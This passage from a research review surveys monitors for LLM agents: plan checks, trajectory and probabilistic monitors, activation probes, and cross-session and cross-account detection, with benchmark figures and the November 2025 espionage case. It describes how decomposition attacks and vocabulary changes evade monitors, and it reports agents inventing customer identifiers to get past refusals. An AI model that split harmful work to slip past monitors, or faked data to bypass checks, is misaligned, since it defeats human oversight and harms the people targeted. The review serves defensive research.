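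A history of 20 steps would cover nearly all the runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded. In the running example, the guard would probably receive the file read along with the email. In a longer run, the agent might open the report 30 steps before it writes to the client, and the guard would then have no record of the read. History also does little to help a guard judge where a harmless-looking step is leading. *AgentRewind* (2026) prints the instructions for a similar guard, which reads recent context but must "judge only the proposed tool action" and disregard later steps. (Monitors that learn to assess a whole run as it develops are the subject of the next section.)

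### The two checks on the same tasks

The closest direct comparison comes from research on household robots. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a robot's plan is physically safe. In one of their examples, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove, and only the combination is dangerous.

The test used 100 plans, one safe and one unsafe for each of 50 tasks. Every step in the unsafe plans looked safe by itself. The same model judged each plan both as a whole and step by step. In the step-by-step check, a plan counted as unsafe if the model judged any of its steps unsafe. The larger model's accuracy was 67% on whole plans and 56% step by step, compared with 50% for guessing.

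According to counts derived from the published scores, the model caught 44 of the 50 unsafe plans and wrongly flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones when it judged whole plans. When it judged single steps, it caught 30 and wrongly flagged 24. Judging whole plans therefore caught 14 more unsafe plans with three more false alarms, but it wrongly flagged more than half of the safe plans. Chen and colleagues chose these cases to be difficult, and the model was 87% accurate on their main test.

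The experiment does not show how checking a plan compares with checking each action during a run. The model made both judgments before the robot moved, using a picture of the room at the start. A check during the run could have detected that the burner was already on when the robot reached for the napkins. The model had also been trained on whole plans, which probably made it worse at judging single steps.

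Dantas and colleagues base another argument for plan checks on what they call the "verifier tax". In one study of customer-service agents, software blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the check. Dantas and colleagues conclude that safety rules need to cover whole plans, but they rate the certainty of the study's evidence as very low. The study also used two fairly weak models. On the same benchmark, stronger models completed more tasks with Agent-C's blocking than without it. The low completion rate may therefore be due more to how the weaker models respond to a refusal than to action checks in general.

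A plan check is also better suited to rules about what must happen later, which Agent-C can check only when the agent tries to finish. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier can reject a plan that leaves this step out.

Some systems use a plan to judge each action. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also called PlanGuard, in which a separate planner lists the agent's expected calls. A call that matches the list exactly can run, and a call to a tool not on the list cannot. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call fits the user's intent. This catches an agent that strays from its task, but in the running example the planner would list an email to the client as an expected call.

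No published study appears to have made a full and fair comparison of plan checks and action checks. Such a comparison would give both checks the same rules, run each alone on the same tasks with real tool results, and count the harm each prevented, the useful work it blocked and the irreversible steps that ran before it raised an alarm. He and colleagues came close, but they did not test the monitor without a plan, and the other systems they tested differed from Soteria in more than when they ran their checks.

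## Models that judge a trajectory as it unfolds

Agents refuse a harmful task far more often when they receive it whole than when they receive it in parts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the difference with DecompBench, a set of 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents worked in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage.

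Each agent received every task both whole and divided into parts, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts, so only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over. If the agent refused any part, the task counted as refused.

| Agents | Refused (whole, in parts) | Fully completed (whole, in parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4%, 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8%, 42.7–68.3% |
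| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8%, 1.8% | 15.7%, 32.0% |

When an agent failed to complete a divided task, it was usually because it made a mistake operating the software. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures.

The agents had little chance of recognising the divided tasks. Three guard models that read each part separately labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, and because the conversation was cleared, an agent could connect the parts only through traces in the files. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with the earlier requests still in the conversation. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a browser, a terminal, files, a database or the note-taking service Notion. Spreading a task over several turns, 3.19 on average, raised the share of harmful tasks that agents completed by 16 percentage points across six models.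 The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every model refused less often.

Only 30.4% of these sequences divide the task, while the others disguise it, so the 16 points do not measure the effect of division alone. Still, the agents refused less often even though they could see the whole conversation. In another test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer conversations generally led to more completed harmful tasks.

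### Rereading or summarising the history

A sequential monitor is a separate language model that judges the run so far after each step, so it needs no formal rule about the order of calls. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a simple version.

1. The monitor keeps a log of everything the agent has produced, with turn numbers.
2. When the agent produces a new message or tool call, the monitor reads the whole log and the new item.
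3. It returns a score for how suspicious the new item is.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold, and the item joins the log whatever the result.

In the running example, where an agent reads a confidential report and emails a summary to a client, such a monitor would have a record of the read when it judged the email. A full log also includes the earlier steps that a guard loses when it keeps only the last 20.

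The drawback is how much the monitor has to reread. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to the log and the monitor rereads the whole log after each step, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about five million over 100. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, avoid this with a running summary. Their system, ShadowMem, has a memory manager M and a judge J. Before the agent's action aₜ runs, the manager updates the summary m using the latest step s, and the judge reads only the summary and the proposed action:

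mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁), and the decision is J(aₜ, mₜ)

If the summary stays at about 500 tokens, the manager and judge together read a little over 2,000 tokens per step, or about 200,000 over the same 100 steps.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to do both jobs. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of an attack made up of harmless-looking tool calls from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. The monitor used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. Against persistent prompt injection, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 73.0% of harmless tasks, about as many as without a defence. ShadowMem usually flagged the attack close to the first hostile turn.

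A summary can leave out something that matters later. If the manager fails to note that the agent opened the confidential report, the judge cannot recover that fact when the email comes. Training rewards the manager for keeping early signs that become important only at the end, but the manager may still omit them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent's behaviour can influence the summary indirectly, so the monitor is only partly isolated from hostile text. *TRACE* (2026) compresses long histories into numerical representations instead of prose.

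### Working out what the history means

Giving a monitor more history does not always improve it. When Dhodapkar and Pishori let a judge model read the three most recent actions instead of one, it caught 57.9% of violations, up from 52.6%, but it also flagged 47.1% of benign cases, up from 38.2%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

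*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested safety checks on 100 pairs of simulated business workflows. Both runs in a pair end with the same action, which breaks a rule in one run and is harmless in the other. For example, an agent might use the same email tool to send a client a confidential summary in one run and a press release in the other. A model that read only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A second check first worked out the state of the workflow, including what the material contained, how sensitive it was, where it was going and whether anyone had approved it. It caught 96% of the violations and approved 94% of the harmless runs. A guard that applied rules to the history without working out the state left 92% of the violations unresolved.

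The gap is this large partly because Cong and colleagues kept a case only if no single action revealed the violation and the reconstructed state did. The better check also received approval records and sensitivity labels that the action-only check did not, so the gap doesn't come only from reading earlier steps. The better check added a median of 0.43 seconds and $0.0028 per action, or about three and a half seconds and two cents for an agent that takes eight actions.

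### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also estimate what the agent is likely to do next. SafetyDrift, the system that Dhodapkar and Pishori built, records three facts about a run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from read-only tools to network access
- whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all

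The data and tool levels can only rise during a run. Twelve rules turn the three facts into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The rules give the following levels for the running example.

| Call | Data | Tool | Reversible | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Sensitive | Read-only | Fully | Mild |
| Write the summary | Sensitive | File writing | Fully | Mild |
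| Email the client | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

The rules do not depend on the email's contents, so the agent would also violate them by emailing a press release after opening the report.

SafetyDrift models an agent's risk level as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from counts of 2,375 steps in 285 recorded runs. An agent at the mild risk level had a 13% chance of a violation at its next step and a 46.3% chance within five steps. The five-step chance was 85.1% for research and communication tasks, but below 5% for system administration and debugging.

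A made-up example shows the calculation. Suppose that once an agent has read sensitive data, each step has a 0.6 chance of leaving it in that state, a 0.1 chance of a violation and a 0.3 chance of finishing the task. Let p be the chance that the run eventually ends in a violation. Either the violation happens at the next step, or the agent stays in the same state and faces the same chance again:

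p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The chance of harm within h steps is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6ʰ), which is 0.10 after one step, 0.16 after two and about 0.23 after five. The eventual risk is 0.25, so a monitor that intervenes when this risk exceeds 0.2 would stop every run that reads sensitive data, although three in four would have finished harmlessly. With a threshold of 0.3, it would stop none of them at this point.

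With several states, the same reasoning uses matrices. If Q holds the chances of moving between unfinished states and R the chances of moving from them to a final state, the chances of ending in each final state are

B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

In the example, Q is 0.6 and the violation entry of R is 0.1, which again gives 0.25.

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows because their model has no state for finishing the task. If the 0.3 chance of finishing in the example were instead a chance of carrying on, the equation would be p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p = 1. They recognise that real agents finish and stop, so their monitor uses the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

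The monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 with violations and falsely flagged four of the 34 without (11.8%). On average, the alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation.

Most of SafetyDrift's success could come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 recorded runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would catch 96.8% of the violations and flag 11.7% of the harmless runs. SafetyDrift's results on the test runs are almost the same, so they give little evidence that following the agent's steps improves detection.

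The labels are also uncertain. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some "violations" may be emails from which the agent had properly removed the sensitive details. Checking the emails' contents would fix this but require more computation. The monitor's lookup takes less than 0.001 milliseconds, but a language model must first classify about 15% of steps, which takes far longer.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, but builds its states from yes-or-no facts chosen by experts. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the monitor tracks the stove and the robot's location. The monitor intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

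Recorded runs may miss rare events, and raw counts would give any unrecorded transition a probability of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds a small number α to the count for every physically possible transition. If a state has k possible transitions and appears N times in the records, a transition recorded n times gets the probability (n + α) / (N + kα). With α = 1, N = 184 and k = 4, a transition that was never recorded would get a probability of 1 in 188.

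For self-driving cars, ProbGuard provided warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. For household agents, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the usual task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test agents that handle email or documents. Their method would need new states for that work and new recordings to learn the probabilities from.

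### Alarms that come too early

A monitor should intervene after a real sign of danger appears but before the harm becomes irreversible. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models could decide whether and when to intervene and identify the risk. The benchmark has 1,139 trajectories, each marked with the first sign of danger and the turn that triggers the harm. In one, the first sign is a warning that files are critical assets, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. An intervention is perfect if it comes at or after the first sign but before the trigger, and the model identifies the right kind of risk.

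| Model | Perfect | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.74% | 31.08% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.42% | 31.69% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.79% | 64.27% | 0.00% |
| Average of 16 models | 28.22% | 46.61% | 0.44% |

The models rarely raised late alarms, whereas the rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on recorded attacks often raised no alarm until the last harmful call. PASTABench counts an alarm at the trigger as late, even if it comes in time to block the call. The table may understate missed dangers, because Sun and colleagues calculate the "on-time" rate by subtracting early and late alarms from 100%, and the remainder may include runs in which a model never intervened.

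Early alarms prevent harm but also stop useful work. In the running example, an alarm when the agent opens the report would be too early, because the employee wants the agent to read it. The monitor should wait until the agent tries to send the summary. PASTABench can't show how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary work, because all its trajectories lead to harm.

Many models seem to react to alarming words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, then counted how many alarms that had come too early moved into the correct period. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 115 such improvements, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B, an open model that had raised nearly as many early alarms. They conclude that open models largely lose their ability to anticipate danger without these words. Their count does not establish this, because it includes only alarms whose timing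 improved, not correct alarms that disappeared.

### False alarms on completed runs

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 completed trajectories, about half of them unsafe. The trajectories averaged nine turns, and in some, a risk introduced early took effect only several turns later. The benign firing rates below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Unsafe runs caught | Benign firing rate | F1 |
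|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | about 40% | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | about 23% | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | about 18% | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent runs | 88.9% | about 61% | 71.1 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 score but flags about twice as many safe runs as Gemini 3 Flash. False alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms than in these results if the models were in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of runs are harmful. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out, a company can stop or escalate only a small share of harmless traffic, so the useful figure is the share of harmful runs caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. That rate can't be set for a model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", because it has no threshold to adjust.

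The models were also poor at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe runs and the type of failure in 13.5%. These scores are low partly because each question has only one accepted answer per run, even when several explanations are reasonable. Even so, a person reviewing an alarm should not rely heavily on the model's explanation.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests guards in the middle of a trajectory. Its 12 categories include prompt injection, privacy leaks, and operational failures such as invented details and mismatches with a tool's interface. A guard designed to find offensive or dangerous text may miss an invented amount in a payment request.

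In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that looks for dangerous chains of tool calls. It works with SafeScientist, an agent system that plans research, runs experiments and writes papers. Before each tool call, a language model checks whether the request is harmful, whether the call is safe by itself, and whether it forms a dangerous chain with all the earlier calls. Warnings from the planning stage remain visible in later stages. If the monitor blocks or changes a call, it suggests a safer way to continue the research.

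SciTrace found 78.8% of the dangerous chains that SafeScientist's single-call monitor had missed. This figure excludes the chains that SafeScientist caught, so it is not an overall detection rate. With Qwen2.5-72B, the chain check alone raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 89.7%, while carrying warnings forward raised it only to 79.2%. Together they raised it to 92.5%. All of the benchmark's tasks involve some risk, so the results do not show how often SciTrace would interfere with ordinary research.

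### Reading a model's internal states

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that these numbers can contain evidence of danger that a guard model's answer does not reflect. The study used pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe with identical messages and final actions. The two trajectories in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe version.

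Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe run in each pair a higher risk score. Jiao and Anderson then used other pairs to find the direction in which the models' internal activations shifted between safe and unsafe runs. Projecting each run onto this direction ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When they made the same change to a tool the agent never called, the ranking was close to chance, so the signal was not simply a response to missing text.

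Their monitor, TACIT, gives a trajectory to a language model and turns the internal numbers x from one layer into a probability of danger:

s = σ(u · x + c)

Here u is a list of learned weights, c is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets u and c but leaves the language model unchanged. The monitor uses the internal states of its own model, not the agent's, so it also works for agents whose developers keep their models private.

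The simplest version of TACIT has about 5,000 trainable parameters and answers in 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, which writes out its verdict. Speed matters if a check runs before every call, and *ToolSafe* (2026) criticises guards that use complex reasoning as too slow for this. However, Jiao and Anderson tested TACIT on whole trajectories, so its timing during a run is unknown.

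A monitor can also look for warnings in an agent's internal states. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) examines internal signals linked to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It argues that a monitor should interpret such a signal together with the agent's situation and available actions, because the signal does not directly give the probability of a harmful action.

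*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a system that uses internal states to influence the agent directly. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the trajectory into a numerical signal and feeds it into the agent's model to steer the agent away from harmful actions. On tests that include MT-AgentRisk, ReDiR reduced attack success to below 8%, compared with about 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. It still worked with eight kinds of tools not used in its training. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Dai and colleagues tested it only on fairly small open models.

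### Test runs written by models

Language models wrote much of the data in these tests. Researchers have good reason to simulate harmful runs, since real records are scarce, often private and sometimes dangerous to produce. But a monitor may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the data instead of signs of danger.

Jiao and Anderson's results suggest that this is a serious problem. They trained TACIT on six benchmarks together, then repeated the training, leaving out a different benchmark each time. The scores below are for the most accurate version of TACIT on Qwen3-4B. They are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs.

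| Benchmark | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 |

On TraceSafe, TACIT's score fell to roughly chance level, probably in part because each benchmark defines "unsafe" by its own policy. TACIT's average was still higher than AgentDoG's 61.1 on the same runs. AgentDoG did better on ATBench, with 61.3, but its developers had made its training data with the same method that produced ATBench.

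Human checks can remove some errors. Reviewers read every ATBench trajectory and corrected five verdicts and 165 of the more detailed labels. In PASTABench, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the trajectories, GPT-4o marked the first signs and triggers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them again. People agreed with the final labels 90.4% of the time. But GPT-4o also scored highest on the benchmark, and it may have benefited from helping to write the answers. Checking labels also cannot show whether the trajectories resemble those of a real agent.

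Recordings of agents at work are a better test. OpenAgentSafety's runs come from five agents using real software. When Jiao and Anderson left OpenAgentSafety out of training, TACIT scored 57.3 on it and AgentDoG scored 49.3.

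## Harm divided among sessions, accounts and agents

A monitor that reads one run can assess only what happened in that run. Suppose that on Monday an employee asks an agent to summarise a confidential report and save the summary in the working folder. On Tuesday a colleague starts a new session and asks the agent to send that file to a client. Monday's run contains no outgoing message, and nothing in Tuesday's run marks the file as confidential, so a monitor could read each run accurately and still miss the leak.

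*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines harm of this kind. Let h be a harmful aim and q₁ to qₖ the requests that somebody makes. The harm appears only in their union if

(q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ) ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The requests may belong to one conversation or go to different agents. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately then has the same handicap as one that reads a conversation one message at a time.

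The benchmark's data cover only single conversations. In 1,165 of its runs, a user makes a series of requests. About half of these runs are harmful, and the harmful ones typically have seven requests. The results below are for monitors that use Gemma 4, a small open model, and raise an alarm on at most 10% of harmless runs. An alarm is on time if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's aim.

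| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful runs caught | First alarm on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, for the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that another model call picks from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, as they did on PASTABench. Judging intent also failed on prompt injection, where the monitor did little better than chance. Judging the agent's action worked well on both threats.

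These runs seem easier to catch than the definition implies. In the first row, a monitor that read one message at a time caught 78.4% of the harmful runs, which it could not have done if every part had looked harmless. In many of those runs, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end.

### The November 2025 case

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group gave Claude small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

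Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, which it attributes to the "sustained nature of the attack". It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". The two descriptions are compatible, because persistent activity could have led Anthropic to the campaign and joined records could then have shown its extent. But the detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions, and Anthropic said it was prototyping ways to detect such attacks earlier.

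Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works in a similar way.

### Adding up one user's sessions

The simplest way to join sessions is to group them by user. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, first measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. They gave nine models two harmful tasks. The average success rate was 18.7% when the tasks were given in one request, 26% when they were spread over several turns of a conversation, and 37.4% when they were divided among separate sessions. Dividing the tasks made little difference for two of the models.

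Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained.

1. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires.
2. A language model reads the agent's outputs from each session, but not the user's requests, and marks which components they contain. This gives a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, for session j.
3. Software combines the rows into V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ, which has a one wherever any session has a one.
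4. The software flags the user if V contains a large enough share of the components of any attack.

Magnet ignores the requests because a user can easily give an innocent reason for them. Like Spera's closure, it checks for dangerous combinations, but it counts only what the user has actually received.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 cases. Magnet's share of correct alarms is derived from its published scores.

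| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Reads the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from joining the sessions, and Magnet's inventory added only three percentage points. The inventory helped more when the researchers filled the history with repeated messages. At the highest level of repetition, the detection rate fell from 59% to 43% for the second detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

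The test favours Magnet because experts had already listed the components of both attacks. Magnet cannot recognise an attack that nobody has broken into components in advance. Its entries also never expire, so a wrong entry stays on a user's record. Somebody who does varied legitimate work for years could collect a suspicious set. A person with several accounts has a separate inventory for each, and all of them may look incomplete.

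### Reading accounts together

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built groups requests by content, whichever account they come from. It processes each request as it arrives.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with the centre of each existing group of conversations. The conversation joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
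3. Each group keeps a store of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates. The software adds up the highest scores, so several weak signals can together justify a closer look.
4. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the group has gathered enough evidence, a second language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

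If 27,000 past conversations form 500 groups, for example, comparing a request with the groups takes 500 comparisons instead of 27,000. The second model processed very few requests, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

For a test, Brown and colleagues built an attack that divided cybersecurity exercises among accounts. An ordinary monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. The researchers hid 50 such campaigns in harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats.

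| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table does not show this directly, because the refusal rates differ between the two levels of traffic. A large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so its results could be worse than those at either level.

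The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, its detection time at the 99th percentile was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary monitor. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, since a missed campaign counts at its full length. At this setting the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns but refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, or about 1,170 out of 27,200. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many.

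Six people with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests among neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous old conversations could stay in a group's store and cause false alarms. The final version searches several neighbouring groups and shows the second model only the most suspicious conversations.

Grouping requests by meaning has a more basic weakness, because parts of one project may involve very different topics. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless example of a robot builder who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to match requests that serve the same aim, even when the topics differ. This model found related requests better than much larger models trained to match by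 meaning. A second model then evaluates the new request together with the related ones.

### When innocent requests look the same

Better matching cannot reveal whether two strangers are working together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two situations. In the first, one person uses three accounts to request different pieces of a harmful task, then combines the answers. In the second, three unrelated people make the same requests for their own purposes. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so any monitor that relies on those requests must treat the cases alike.

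The researchers also calculate what protection costs. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, and that 40, 25 and 10 innocent people also ask for the first, second and third. The service can stop the task by withholding any one piece, so it does least damage by refusing everybody who asks for the third. This always stops the attacker and wrongs ten people. If the service does this only half the time, it wrongs five people on average and the attacker succeeds half the time. In general, the lowest success rate the service can achieve is

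max{0, 1 − B/D}

where B is the average number of innocent requests it refuses and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every harmful task. The formula assumes that everyone asks once and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the others.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Stopping every task meant refusing 17.54% of the innocent requests if they all came from new accounts. If innocent users had recognisable returning accounts and the attacker used new ones, the figure fell to about 0.8%, because the service could refuse newcomers and trust the rest. This advantage shrinks if people can retry after a refusal. With refusals of innocent requests limited to 1%, the attacker succeeded 37.09% of the time with two attempts and 92.10% with sixteen.

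An adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped no attacks when it was limited to refusing at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. It distinguished requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic, but not the attacker from other people who wanted the same pieces. This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the tests differed. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web conversations as harmless traffic, allowed more refusals and let the monitor read the agents' actions, whereas Sun and colleagues chose innocent requests that matched the attacker's as closely as possible. How well such a monitor works therefore depends on how many innocent users want the same things as an attacker, which public data do not show.

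### Separate agents and separate providers

Cooperating agents can reveal a secret that none of them holds alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this by giving each agent a table of partial data that is harmless by itself. One table might link customer numbers to names, and another might link the same numbers to products. Anyone who gets answers from both agents can learn what a named customer bought, and may be able to infer an illness from the purchase.

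A privacy limit on each agent does not solve this. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) writes such a limit as

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

where I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) is the number of bits that agent i's output reveals about its own secret and εᵢ is the permitted amount. Even if every agent obeys its limit, a chain of agents can leak much more. Separate outputs can also combine. If one agent publishes a random bit r and another publishes s ⊕ r, neither output reveals the secret bit s, but the two together do.

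Instructions to the agents help only a little. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a test in which step-by-step reasoning blocked 31% to 39% of attempts to reconstruct private facts from several agents' answers. It argues that defences for groups of agents should consider who is about to receive each piece of data, as FIDES does for a single agent. That may not be enough if the recipient is entitled to each piece but not to the combination, because the check would also need a record of what the recipient already has.

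A company that runs all the agents can merge their records into one trajectory ordered by time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* suggests watching the coordinating agent, whose record contains every request it sends to the others, but does not test the idea. This monitoring would not work if the attacker ran the coordinator elsewhere, as Brown and colleagues say happened in the November 2025 case.

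Requests can also go to different providers, and *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe alone. A provider normally has records only of its own service. Anthropic describes one criminal group that stole access keys for several providers from a single AI vendor. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners, but generally after an investigation has found something.

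*BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a way for services to share warnings without sharing users' text. When one service flags a suspected prompt injection, it converts the prompt into a string of bits, randomly changes some of them and sends the resulting fingerprint to the other services. They compare it with their own fingerprints, and a small number of differing bits suggests a similar prompt. Changing more bits protects privacy better but makes matching less reliable, and at the most private setting the fingerprints are useless. The method starts from a prompt that already looks suspicious, so it would miss a harmful task whose parts all look harmless.

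### The cost of linking people

To link requests, a provider has to record what people ask and compare it across users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses, because these are harder for an attacker to change than a user ID. These identifiers also reveal more about users who are not attackers, and a whole office may share one internet address.

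Requests reliably linked to an account may still come from someone other than its owner. Anthropic found that one attacker had worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. A monitor that adds up activity by key would combine the attacker's requests with an innocent customer's and could attribute both to the customer.

People may also look like a coordinated group because they have the same job or homework. Brown and colleagues instruct the second model in their monitor to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of misuse. Students who use separate accounts for the same security assignment could fit that description. Brown and colleagues also instruct the model to allow isolated, defensive or educational work, but they acknowledge in the instructions that the test's policy can block legitimate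 defensive work.

An average refusal rate can hide this unfairness. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless requests resemble parts of an attack, and the service refuses 17.54% of those and no other harmless requests. It refuses about 0.18% of all harmless requests, but people who do that kind of work have more than one in six of these requests refused.

A service can reduce the harm of a false match by refusing one request instead of banning the account, and by having a person review the evidence before taking further action. Sun and colleagues list other ways to get evidence that the requests cannot provide, including reputation, payment and privacy-preserving credentials. Such a credential could prove that somebody has only one account without revealing who they are. All of these would make the service harder for some honest people to use, and a determined attacker may still get around them.

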